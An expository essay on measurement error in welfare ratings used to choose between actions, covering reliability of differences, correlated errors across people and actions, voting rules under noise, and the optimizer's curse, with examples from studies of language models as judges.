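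If two ratings each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, the reliability of their difference, R_D, is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. For example, if each rating has a variance of 100, of which 90 is true variance and 10 is noise, their covariance is 80. Subtracting one rating from the other leaves a true variance of only 20 (90 + 90 − 2 × 80), while the noise variances add up to 20, so half the variance of the difference is noise. The ratings were reliable mostly because they distinguished benches from flood defences, which the council never has to choose between.

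| Correlation between the two ratings (each with reliability 0.9) | Reliability of the difference | Average reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 30% |

If the two errors have correlation c, the formula becomes R_D = 1 − (1 − R)(1 − c)/(1 − r). With R at 0.9, r at 0.8 and c at 0.5, the reliability of the difference is 0.75 instead of 0.5, because part of the error cancels. If a contrast effect makes c −0.5, the reliability falls to 0.25. We therefore can't determine how reliable the comparisons are from a coefficient for single ratings. The simplest remedy is to rate both actions in each case twice, subtract one action's rating from the other's within each run, and correlate the differences between runs.

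### Bias can raise the coefficient

Lee and Harris note that bias can make a measure less valid without making it less reliable. If the bias varies from item to item and an analyst includes it in the coefficient, it counts as part of the true-score variance and raises the coefficient.

For example, suppose that the true welfare differences between the actions in a set of pairs have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1. Repeated estimates correlate at 0.8, and the procedure picks the worse action in 15% of pairs on average. Now suppose the rater also has a fixed prejudice for or against each action, unrelated to welfare, which adds a variance of 5 to the estimated differences. Repeated estimates now correlate at (4 + 5)/10 = 0.9, but the correlation between the estimates and the truth falls from 0.89 to 0.63, and the procedure picks the worse action in 28% of pairs.

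*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges of which of two answers is better, presenting each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, meaning that their verdicts hardly changed on a rerun. Yet Qwen chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, and Gemini did so 62.5% of the time. A judge unaffected by position would choose each position 50% of the time. All the judges ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness in a model's output, which makes high agreement between runs easier to reach.

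### A test with few close calls

Accuracy tests have a similar weakness to reliability coefficients, because their results depend on which pairs they include. An early example for welfare ratings is the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, the 2020 dataset of worker-ranked scenarios that Hendrycks and colleagues used for their pleasantness scores. In one pair, learning on your birthday that you have cancer ranks as less bad than learning it on your wedding day. A model scores each scenario separately, and its accuracy is the share of pairs it orders correctly.

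The best model in the original paper, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 81.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-3, which rated each scenario from 1 to 10, scored 73.7%. On a second test set, built from the examples that were hardest for two smaller models, ALBERT-xxlarge scored 67.4% and GPT-3 scored 64.8%.

Before testing anything, the team had other workers redo the rankings and threw out sets with substantial disagreement. People are most likely to disagree about scenarios that are almost equally pleasant, so this step will have removed close calls more than clear ones. Some close pairs probably remain, because the filter was fairly lenient and kept a set if a majority of seven workers agreed with its ranking. The harder test set doesn't restore the close pairs that were removed. Its pairs had to be difficult for small models, and misleading wording can make a pair difficult even when the difference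 in pleasantness is large.

Such a filter can greatly raise a rater's score. In the earlier calculation with a reliability of 0.90, the rater orders 90% of pairs correctly. If the test drops every pair with a margin smaller than σ_D, the same rater orders 97% of the remaining pairs correctly.

The filter was reasonable for the paper's purpose, which was to test whether models know things that people widely agree on. But the paper's accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well models judge close calls. In one of its own examples, a model called RoBERTa-large got a close call wrong, giving a score of 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 14.9 to winning $101,000.

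Recent models do much better on the task. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), whose current version covers 13 open-weight models, reports an average score of 0.87 in English and a best score of 0.99, from Qwen3.5-9B. (The score is weighted F1, which is close to accuracy when the two answers are about equally common.) These models saw both scenarios at once and picked one, rather than rating each scenario separately. If close calls made up 2% of the test, a model that got every clear pair right and guessed at random on the close ones would still score 99%.

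Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, kept the separate scoring. They tested five reward models, which are programs that score text so developers can train other models on the scores. With one fixed question as the prompt, the five models put between 42% and 59% of the ETHICS pairs in the right order. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation instead, they got between 69% and 79%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez attributed the near-chance results to the format of the test. The reward models date from 2024, so their scores can't be compared directly with those of newer models, but changing the prompt raised the largest model's score from 42% to 69% on the same pairs.

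### Reliability as part of a decision

A measure's quality depends on the decision it serves. In *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser proposed judging a test by how much it improves an employer's decisions compared with having no test, minus the cost of testing. By that standard, even a perfectly reliable test is worth nothing to an employer who will hire every applicant.

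In 1977, Robert Brennan and Michael Kane proposed an index for tests with a pass mark. If M is the average squared distance between people's true scores and the pass mark, and E is the error variance, then

index = M/(M + E)

The index is high when most people are far from the pass mark, even if their true scores are so close together that the ordinary coefficient is low. It suits this problem well because a choice between two actions is a test with a pass mark of zero. The procedure picks the first action if the estimated difference is above zero. For a single pair with margin Δ, the index is Δ²/(Δ² + σ_D²). With σ_D at 1, it is 0.90 for the pair with a margin of 3 and 0.01 for the pair with a margin of 0.1.

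One minus this index equals Cantelli's bound on the chance of a reversal. An index of 0.90 for a single pair therefore guarantees that the pair reverses in at most 10% of runs, however the noise is distributed. Over many pairs, M is an average, and a few very wide margins can raise it, just as the terrible sixth proposal raised the council's coefficient. The guarantee then applies only to the pairs whose own margins are wide enough.

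Other measures assess the verdicts themselves. Breyer and Lewis (1994), in *Pass-Fail Reliability for Tests With Cut Scores*, describe a way to use one sitting of a test to estimate how likely a person is to pass both or fail both of two alternate forms. Lee and Harris call this kind of probability classification consistency, and distinguish it from classification accuracy, the chance that a person's verdict matches the one their true score would give. For a welfare procedure, inconsistency corresponds to a flip and inaccuracy to a reversal, except that a true score still includes the rater's bias.

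### What if nobody knows the margin?

One possible objection to replacing the coefficient with this ratio is that the true margin is unknown. An analyst can measure R and σ_D by repeating ratings, but the council has only an estimate of the margin, such as a 3-point lead for the clinic in a single run.

Under the same assumptions as the arccos formula, we can work out the chance of error from that estimate. Given an estimated difference d, the true difference follows a normal distribution with mean R·d and variance R·σ_D². The procedure picks the action that is ahead, so it is wrong if the true difference has the opposite sign to d. Writing d for the size of the lead,

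chance that the choice is wrong = Φ(−√R · d/σ_D)

where R is again the reliability of the differences. Take the council's lead of 3 points and the σ_D of about 5 from its four runs:

| Reliability of the differences | Best estimate of the true lead | Chance that the choice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 28% |

Treating the observed 3-point lead as the true margin would give a 27% chance of a mistake, which is too low in every row. This underestimate is largest when R is low, because true margins are then usually small and most of an observed lead is luck. With R at 0.5, the council would need a lead of about 11.6 points to reduce the chance of a mistake to 5%.

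The formula relies on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The true differences are normal with mean zero. If most cases are near-ties and a few have huge margins, a modest lead comes from a near-tie more often than the formula allows, and the chance of error is higher.
- The case at hand resembles the cases that supplied R. A council that sends only its contested decisions to the procedure should estimate R from contested decisions.
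- The noise is normal and has the same σ_D in every case. A rater may be much noisier about an unfamiliar policy than about a bus route.
- There is no bias. A fixed prejudice inflates an R estimated from repeated ratings and also shifts d, so the formula will tend to make the procedure look safer than it is.

The first two are the hardest to check because nobody observes true differences directly. An analyst can at least compare the variance of estimated differences in past cases with σ_D² and see whether a normal curve fits their distribution. Someone who doubts the result can compute the chance of error for several plausible values of R, as in the table, and see whether the answer changes enough to matter.

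### What the coefficient is still good for

The formula for an unknown margin uses the reliability coefficient, R, to determine how far to shrink an estimated lead. R is useful for this as long as it describes differences between actions of the kind being compared.

The reliability coefficient is also useful for comparing raters. Lee and Harris describe it as a convenient unitless scale for comparing instruments, whereas a standard error is in the units of one particular scale. If one rater uses a scale from 0 to 10 and another a scale from 0 to 100, we can't compare their standard errors directly, but we can compare their coefficients if both rated the same set of actions. This comparison still leaves out bias.

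Correlational research needs the coefficient for another reason, which Lance and colleagues also mention. Noise weakens the observed correlation, whose expected value is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two quantities truly correlate at 0.5 and a researcher measures each with a reliability of 0.7, the expected correlation in the data is 0.35.

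A low coefficient for differences over a wide range of actions is a good reason to reject a rater. At a coefficient of 0.2, the average reversal rate is 35%, and it would be higher on a shortlist of similar options. For a rater who passes that check, Brennan recommends almost always reporting error variances alongside the coefficient. For a choice between two actions, the variance to report is σ_D².

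## How do errors add up over many people, and which cancel?

A utilitarian total is a sum over people, so its error depends on how the errors for different people combine. Suppose the council rates the clinic and the bus separately for each of n residents and subtracts the bus's rating from the clinic's. The true difference averages δ per resident. Each estimated difference also contains two errors. One is independent across residents and has standard deviation s. The other is a *shared error*, which is the same for every resident in a given run and has standard deviation c. For example, the rater may be gloomy about buses that day.

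The true differences add up to nδ. The independent errors partly offset each other, so their variances add up to ns². The shared error enters the sum n times with the same sign, which gives it a variance of n²c². Therefore

Δ = nδ and σ_D² = ns² + n²c²

and dividing the margin by the noise gives

Δ/σ_D = δ / √(s²/n + c²)

As n grows, s²/n shrinks towards zero and c² stays where it is, so the ratio can never exceed δ/c. With δ = 0.1 and s = 1, the chance of a reversal is:

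| Residents | c = 0 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 100 | 16% | 19% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 5% | 17% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | 2.5% | 16% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.3% | 16% |

With no shared error (c = 0), a rating for one resident is hardly better than a coin toss, but the sum of a thousand ratings almost never gives the wrong answer. A shared error of 0.1 undoes this improvement. It is a tenth of the size of the independent noise and would be very hard to notice in any one resident's rating, but beyond 100 residents it contributes more to σ_D than all the independent errors together.

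The same result can be put in terms of correlation. Two residents' errors correlate at ρ = c²/(s² + c²), which is just under 1% when c is 0.1. With that correlation, n residents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

residents with independent errors. This number never exceeds 1/ρ, so a city of a million is worth about 100 people.

Summing ratings over many people doesn't correct a bias larger than the margin between the options. If there are 1,000 residents, a bias of 0.15 per resident in favour of the bus, and no shared error, the council makes the wrong choice 94% of the time.

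### One typical person times the headcount

A quicker method is to rate one typical resident and multiply by n. All the error is then shared across residents and is also multiplied by n, so the ratio stays at δ/s however many people there are. In the example, the chance of a reversal is 46% for both a town of ten and a country of ten million.

Dividing the residents into k equal groups and rating a typical member of each raises the ratio to δ√k/s if the errors for different groups are independent. With twenty groups, the chance of a reversal falls to 33%. How much error averages out depends on the number of separate ratings, not the number of people each rating represents.

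Rating errors may not cancel even when a procedure asks about every resident by name. If the rater pictures roughly the same typical person each time, a thousand ratings contain little more information than one.

### Noise in a product

A rating for one person is often a product, such as the intensity of an effect times its duration times its probability. Suppose each factor has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20% of its true value. The product's relative variance is then

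(1 + 0.2²)³ − 1 = 0.125

and its square root is 0.35, so the product is typically off by about 35%. If the clinic's 52 and the bus's 50 each came from such a product, σ_D would be about 25 and the chance of a reversal 47%. To bring that down to 5%, one action would have to be more than twice as good as the other.

Errors in the factors can also be correlated. A rater who is 20% too high on all three factors overstates the product by 73%, while one who is 20% too low on all three understates it by only 49%. If the two cases are equally likely, the product is 12% too high on average, so errors that average to zero in each factor still bias the product.

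If a rater judges intensity separately for each resident, the errors can average out over many people. But every resident's product includes the same probability that the clinic extension opens on time, so a 20% error in that probability changes the total by 20%, however many residents there are.

### Pivato's theorem

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, gives conditions under which summing works even if nobody knows exactly how to compare one person's welfare with another's. Each person i has a utility uᵢ for every action, and a weight wᵢ that converts it to a common scale. A planner wants the action with the highest average of wᵢuᵢ, but can observe only uᵢ plus an error εᵢ. The theorem assumes that:

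- The weights are independent from person to person, average 1 and have a variance of at most σ_w².
- The errors are independent from person to person, average zero and have a variance of at most σ_ε². One person's errors about different actions may be correlated.
- The weights are independent of the errors.
- For every action, the average of uᵢ² over the population is below M².

The planner ignores the unknown weights and picks the action with the highest average observed utility. Let t be the welfare loss per person that the planner will tolerate, and p the acceptable chance of a larger loss. According to the theorem, the chosen action is within t of the best with a probability of at least 1 − p if

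n ≥ 8(M²σ_w² + σ_ε²) / (p·t²)

In Pivato's example, utilities lie between −9 and 9, M is 5, σ_w² is 1 and σ_ε² is 5. A planner then needs 600,000 people to be 99% sure of coming within 0.2 of the optimum. The unknown weights account for most of that number, because they contribute 25 of the 30 in the bracket. A planner who knew the weights would need only 100,000.

In the proof, the gap between an action's observed average and its true average has a mean of zero and a variance of at most (M²σ_w² + σ_ε²)/n. Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a gap larger than x to the variance divided by x², so here the chance of a gap above t/2 is less than p/2. The planner can choose an action more than t below the best only by underrating the best action by more than t/2 or overrating the chosen one by more than t/2. The chances of these two errors add up to less than p.

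That last step is sound for two actions but isn't justified for more. Chebyshev's inequality applies to an action fixed in advance, but the planner picks the winning action partly because its error was high. Covering all m actions at once requires replacing the 8 with 4m. With ten actions, the example needs 3 million people.

In another respect, the theorem overstates the number of people needed, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for any distribution of errors. The sum of many independent errors usually has a close to normal distribution. If we assume it does here, about 16,000 people would be enough in the example with two actions.

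If the best action beats the next best by more than t per person, a procedure that comes within t of the optimum must choose the best action. The population required therefore depends on the margin per person, and rises with the inverse square of that margin. With Pivato's numbers and two actions, a margin just above 0.2 requires 600,000 people, and one just above 0.02 requires 60 million.

### Are the errors independent?

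Pivato concluded that utilitarianism is fairly easy to achieve in a large population with the right statistical regularities. The most important regularity here is that people's errors are independent. Pivato (2017) weakens this requirement in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. A large group's average can still converge on the truth if the average covariance between members' errors shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

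Errors that are correlated only within households still cancel as the population grows. If the errors are identical within each household of four, 1,000 residents average out errors only as well as 250 independent residents would, and the chance of a reversal rises from 0.08% to 6%. With 4,000 residents, it falls back to 0.08%. A constant error shared by everyone does not cancel, because the average covariance stays near c² at any population size.

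Shared sources of information can cause such errors. Pivato gives the example of a committee of engineers who all read the same technical reports. He also describes a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that if everyone relies on a small set of unreliable sources, even a huge group can be no more reliable than those sources. When one official or one language model rates every resident, the procedure has only one source.

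According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), studies consistently find that language models standing in for survey respondents produce samples that vary too little and flatten or caricature groups. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews work on "twins", models given detailed information about a real person to predict that person's answers. One set of twins reached 88% of the accuracy that human consistency would allow, but their answers varied markedly less than people's. On new material, twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.20 and fell back towards the population average.

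Ratings that fall back towards the average can still add up to the right total. If a model gave every resident the town's true average, the sum would be right even though each rating was wrong. The total goes wrong when the model has the wrong average, or when an action mainly affects people who differ from the average. For example, a night bus helps shift workers most. A model that rates them as typical residents understates the gain for each of them, so the total error grows with the number of shift workers.

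A procedure can also give groups the wrong weight. Suppose shift workers make up 20% of the town and would each be 3 points better off with the bus, while everyone else would be 1 point better off with the clinic. The clinic wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points per resident. If the procedure's sample contains 30% shift workers, the bus appears to win by 0.2. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a general limit on this kind of error. Let w be each group's true share and q the share the procedure uses. The squared error in the average is at most Σ(q − w)²/w times the variance between the groups' averages. Here that is 0.0625 × 2.56 = 0.16, so the error can be at most 0.4, exactly the gap between the true and apparent results. Differences between groups therefore cause this error only when the shares are wrong.

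Using several models as raters helps less than using the same number of independent raters, because the models' errors are correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models acting as judges. By the formula given earlier for correlated residents, these ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier models, including ones from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that its nine judges are equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones, and reports that the best single judge did better than the panel.

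Both papers concern other kinds of judgment, so the correlation for welfare ratings could be higher or lower. *CARE* (2026) models errors that arise because all the judges react to the same irrelevant features of a text, such as its length or formality. Errors in welfare ratings could easily be correlated for the same reason. For example, a wordier description of the bus could raise its ratings from every model and for every resident.

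### Errors that cancel between actions

Sharing an error across *people* is harmful, but sharing it across *actions* is helpful. By Thurstone's law, if the errors in two actions' ratings correlate at ρ, then

σ_D² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If the errors in two ratings each have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the standard deviation of their difference, σ_D, is 1.41. If the errors correlate at 0.9, σ_D² is 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so σ_D is 0.45. For a margin of 1 point, the correlation reduces the chance of a reversal from 24% to 1.3%, although each rating is as noisy as before.

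What happens to an error in the council's total therefore depends on which actions and which people it affects:

| | Affects one resident | Affects every resident |
|---|---|---|
| Affects both actions equally | Cancels: the rater thinks Ann is gloomier than she is | Cancels: the rater uses the scale harshly |
| Affects one action | Averages out: the rater misjudges how often Ann would take the bus | Accumulates: the rater overestimates how reliably night buses run |

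An error cancels fully only if it is the same size for both actions. Suppose the rater is unsure how much good health is worth, and any error about this shifts the clinic's rating by 3 points for every point it shifts the bus's. The two errors are perfectly correlated, but two thirds of the clinic's error remains in the difference between the ratings. An error in the weight given to Ann's feelings also remains, because it multiplies any difference between the two actions' effects on her.

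### Comparing actions head to head

A procedure can be designed so that errors cancel. The essay *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* argues that estimating each option's value and then picking the option with the higher estimate is not always the best way to choose, even for people whose estimates are unbiased.

Suppose Alice and Bob each estimate the value of a different project that reduces carbon emissions. Alice estimates how much her project would cut emissions, A₁, and how much human life improves per unit of reduction, A₂, and reports A₁ × A₂. Bob does the same for his project and reports B₁ × B₂. Because A₂ and B₂ estimate the same quantity, Alice's project is better exactly when it cuts emissions more. Multiplying by two separate estimates of that quantity adds avoidable noise to the comparison.

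Suppose two projects cut emissions by 110 and 100 tonnes. Each estimate of tonnes cut has an error of 3%, and each estimate of the value of a tonne has an error of 20%. Multiplying tonnes by value and comparing the results picks the worse project 37% of the time, compared with 1.2% when only the tonnes are compared.

The essay answers three objections:

- *Alice and Bob could update on each other's work.* That would solve this case, but most pairs of estimates have no step so plainly in common. A health programme and a school programme in a poor country both depend on its social dynamics and on long-term effects, and it may be very hard to work out what one estimate implies for the other.
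- *One person making both estimates would be consistent.* The essay's author gets different results when estimating the same thing twice without remembering the first answer. A reader's comment adds a 2008 experiment in which averaging one person's two answers, given two weeks apart, brought a third of the accuracy gained by asking two people.
- *Real problems don't factor so neatly.* Often they do in part. For two health programmes, one can ask which reaches more people and which does more for each person reached, without deciding what health is worth.

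The argument about common factors is convincing. A procedure that needs the value of a tonne, or the chance of a recession, should estimate it once and use the same figure for every action. It is less clear how far to go beyond that. The essay suggests concentrating on the most important comparisons and assuming the rest cancel out. If the rest favour one side, this replaces random error with a bias that is the same on every run.

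Asking a rater directly which of two actions is better goes further, but has drawbacks such as position bias, a tendency to favor an action because of where it is listed. This bias adds up over every resident if the procedure always lists the clinic first. Listing each action first for half of the residents removes most of this error.

Cycles, like the one in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about the runaway car, are harder to deal with because they leave no best action, and the outcome depends on which pair the procedure compares last. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models acting as judges had cyclic preferences, so when every option was compared with a single baseline, the ranking depended on which baseline was used. Separate numerical ratings can't form a cycle within a run, because numbers always have an order.

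Direct comparisons also leave out how much better one action is than the other. This matters little if the rater compares the actions' effects on the whole town, but it matters a lot if the procedure combines separate comparisons for each resident.

### Adding up ranks instead of ratings

Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, studied a procedure that combines predicted rankings. They worked with a non-profit that decides which organisation gets each donation of food. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each made about 100 choices between pairs of possible recipients. A model of each person then predicted how that person would rank the possible recipients of a new donation. The models got about 90% of pairwise choices right.

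The team asked which voting rule is most likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones. They compared two kinds:

- *Borda count* gives an option m − 1 points for each voter who ranks it first out of m, m − 2 for each who ranks it second, and so on down to 0.
- *Pairwise-majority consistent rules* follow the majority on every pair of options, whenever those majorities form a ranking without cycles. Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each option beats, is one of them.

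The errors are assumed to follow the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely by a factor φ for every pair of options in the wrong order. Neighbouring options therefore swap places more often than distant ones.

Kahng and colleagues proved that if two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that prediction errors reverse their order falls exponentially with the number of voters. In simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the error rate also fell quickly as the gap in scores widened.

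Pairwise-majority rules are not robust in this sense, even when every majority is large. The proof uses an example like this one, with ten options and φ = 0.5. Option X is first and Y second for 55% of voters, while the other 45% rank Y first and X last. The predicted rankings put Y above X for a third of the first group, because the two options are adjacent, but put X above Y for fewer than 1% of the second group. Predicted support for X over Y is therefore 37%, and adding voters makes this reversal more certain. Random errors in the rankings bias the vote because they reverse slight preferences more often than strong ones.

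A rule is robust if it reproduces its own error-free result, but that result may not be the one with the most welfare. If each step in the rankings is worth the same amount of welfare, choosing X over Y moves 55% of voters up one step and 45% down nine steps, so Y is much better. Borda count chooses Y with or without the errors. Majority rule chooses X without the errors and Y with them, so the errors improve its choice.

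The robustness proof also assumes that prediction errors are independent across voters. In the food project, every voter's model used the same seven features of the candidates, so a relevant fact outside those seven could not affect any predicted ranking.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, measure voting rules by welfare directly. A rule's *distortion* is the best option's welfare divided by the welfare of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, the number of voters is unlimited, and a voter whose utilities for two options differ by d ranks the better one higher with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). A higher β means less noise. Borda count and Copeland's rule both have a distortion of at most

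β · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for any number of options. At β = 5 this is 5.07, so the chosen option has at least a fifth of the best one's welfare. Plurality, which picks the option with the most first places, can have a distortion above 70 at the same β if there are 150 options.

Copeland's rule thus has the same guarantee as Borda count, even though it belongs to the family that Kahng and colleagues found fragile. The results are compatible because a rule can change its choice often under noise and still never choose an option with very low welfare.

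The guarantee gets worse as voters become less noisy. Suppose 60% of residents prefer the clinic by 0.1 and 40% prefer the bus by 0.9. The bus is better by 0.30 per resident on average, but loses a noise-free vote by 40 to 60. At β = 5, the clinic's supporters often rank the two in the wrong order and the bus's supporters almost never do, so the clinic gets only 38% of the vote. The noise makes the result reflect how strongly people feel. At β = 50, this effect is gone and the clinic is back at 60%. With noise-free votes, the distortion of both Borda count and Copeland's rule is unbounded.

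Using ranks instead of welfare ratings discards how strongly each person prefers one option to another. Pivato identifies conditions under which this does no harm. With two options, a majority picks the better one if the median and average differences in welfare have the same sign, which is certain if the size of the average difference exceeds the standard deviation across people. With more options, giving each rank a suitable number of points comes close to the utilitarian optimum in a large population, provided that people with one order of preference don't systematically care more than people with another. The night bus case doesn't meet this condition, because the residents who want the bus most also have the most at stake.

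Converting ratings to ranks does limit the damage from a large mistake. If a rater mistakenly records a loss of 1,000 points for one resident from the clinic, a sum of ratings includes all 1,000. In a Borda count over three options, the same mistake can change the gap between the clinic's score and the bus's by at most 4 points. Ranks are therefore most attractive when a rater makes occasional huge mistakes and the people on each side have similar amounts at stake.

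## What changes when there are many actions to choose from?

A council usually has more than two proposals. With k actions, the best one has k − 1 rivals, and the choice reverses if noise lifts any of them above it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if Δⱼ is the best action's margin over rival j and σⱼ is the difference noise for that pair, then with normal noise and no bias

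chance of a reversal ≤ Σⱼ Φ(−Δⱼ/σⱼ)

This bound holds no matter how the errors in different ratings are correlated. *Ranking and Selection* (2014) uses a Bayesian version of it in a procedure for picking the best of several simulated systems.

If every rival trails by the same Δ, and each rating has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the bound becomes

(k − 1) · Φ(−Δ/(σ√2))

| Actions | Bound when Δ = 4σ | Exact chance when Δ = 4σ | Highest σ that keeps the bound at 5% |
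|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.43Δ |
| 10 | 2% | 1.7% | 0.28Δ |
| 100 | 23% | 8.5% | 0.22Δ |

The bound is too pessimistic for long lists because every comparison involves the same rating of the best action. When that rating is unusually low, several other actions may be rated above it at once, and the bound counts each separately. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) divides its allowed error among comparisons using the same inequality, and gives this as one reason its procedure chooses correctly more often than guaranteed. The last column shows that going from 2 actions to 100 only halves the tolerable noise. This result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution.

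### Close rivals

The number of actions matters less than how many of them are nearly as good as the best. A single action that is 1σ worse than the best adds 24 percentage points to the bound, slightly more than 99 actions that are each 4σ worse. Another 98 actions that are each 6σ worse would add only 0.1 percentage points.

The council's five proposals are worth from 52 down to 44, and each rating has noise of 3 points. The chance of a wrong choice is 32% with only the clinic and the bus, and 40% with all five. If the last three were as good as the bus, the chance with all five would be 61%. Adding the sixth proposal, worth −50, makes no noticeable difference. Extra ratings are therefore most useful for the few leading actions.

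The best two actions also tend to be closer in value when the list is longer. If true welfare is normally distributed across actions, the expected gap between the best two is 1.13 standard deviations with 2 actions, 0.54 with 10 and 0.36 with 100. Many of the extra reversals therefore lose little welfare, because they are between actions of almost equal value.

Flips are also harder to interpret when there are more than two actions, because two runs can choose different wrong ones. In the case with four proposals tied for second place, a run chooses a wrong action 61% of the time, but two independent runs disagree 76% of the time.

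### The optimizer's curse

An action can rank first because it is good or because its rating is too high, and often both are true. The winner's rating therefore overstates its true welfare on average, even if every rating is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each rating has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three ratings averages 0.85, so the chosen option's rating overstates its value by 0.85 on average. The expected overstatement is 0.56 with two equal options and 1.54 with ten. With 30 it is about 2, according to textbook figures cited in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

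Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that works for any set of true values and doesn't require normal or independent errors. The chosen action's rating is at least as high as the truly best action's, and its true welfare is no higher. Its rating minus its true welfare is therefore at least as large as the best action's. For the best action, this difference averages zero, because its rating is unbiased and the noise doesn't affect which action is truly best. The chosen action's overstatement must then average zero or more.

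For two actions with normal noise, the expected overstatement is σ_D · φ(Δ/σ_D), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With the council's margin of 2 and σ_D of about 5, this is 1.8 points. The winning ratings in its four runs were too high by 1, 2, 3 and 2 points, an average of 2.

The overstatement depends on σ_D, so it is smaller when errors move both ratings together. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each equally likely to be rated too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one rating is too high 75% of the time, and the procedure then picks an overrated option. If the errors always match, the chosen option's rating is as likely to be too low as too high, so the overstatement averages zero.

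Overstatement also shrinks as the options move apart, because the best one then needs less luck to win. The 2006 paper gave figures for three options with equally spaced true values, but a mistake in the simulation made the effect of spacing look too strong. Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the noise | Overstatement in the 2006 paper | Corrected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best |
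|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |

At a gap of 1, the actual overstatement is more than twice the original figure. Even when the procedure chooses the best option 92% of the time, the chosen option's rating is too high by an average of a fifth of a standard deviation.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions for a task, such as solving school maths problems. The system adopted the version that scored highest on a small set of test questions, if it beat the current one. Hu and Tang then checked accuracy on 600 new questions. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy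 on the 600. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The system reused the same test questions in every round, so these figures include luck carried over from earlier rounds. In the first round, before any reuse, the chosen version's score on 16 questions was too high by 9.1 points on average, compared with 9.0 in their statistical model.

Hu and Tang could measure the overstatement because the questions had known answers. Nobody has correct welfare ratings to check against, so a council could adopt one overrated proposal after another without finding out.

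### When does the curse lead to a wrong choice?

In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse makes an estimate too optimistic, which doesn't in itself make the decision bad. If all the ratings are equally noisy, the top-rated action may still be the best choice. The overstatement does harm when someone compares the top rating with a figure that wasn't selected in the same way, such as the project's cost or the known value of doing nothing.

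Having many actions to choose from also does harm when some ratings are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of coins. The first holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. In the reader's trial, the highest label was 60, so picking by label would have yielded 45 coins instead of 50. A single noisy label exceeds 50 about 26% of the time, but at least one of the nine does about 94% of the time.

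### Shrinking ratings towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each rating with a *prior*, which is a distribution of how much welfare actions of this kind produce, before anyone has rated them. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and a rating x has normal noise with variance σ². The best estimate of the action's true welfare is then

m + w · (x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

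This *shrinks* the rating towards the prior mean, and shrinks noisier ratings more. The weight w is the reliability coefficient of ratings with that much noise.

If all the ratings have the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage moves them all towards one point by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) proves that, with equal noise, ranking by the chance that the true value is above a threshold also gives the same order.

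When some ratings are noisier than others, shrinking them toward the prior mean can change their order. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, a rating of 2.0 with a noise variance of 1 shrinks by half, to 1.0, while a rating of 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25 shrinks by only a fifth, to 1.2. The procedure should therefore choose the second action, although its rating is lower. The chance that the second action is actually better is only 59%.

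Different priors can also change the order, even if the noise is equal. Suppose two actions are rated 2.0 and 1.8, and the noise variance and prior variance are 1 for both. If the first action belongs to a type that averages 0 and the second to a type that averages 1, the shrunken values are 1.0 and 1.4.

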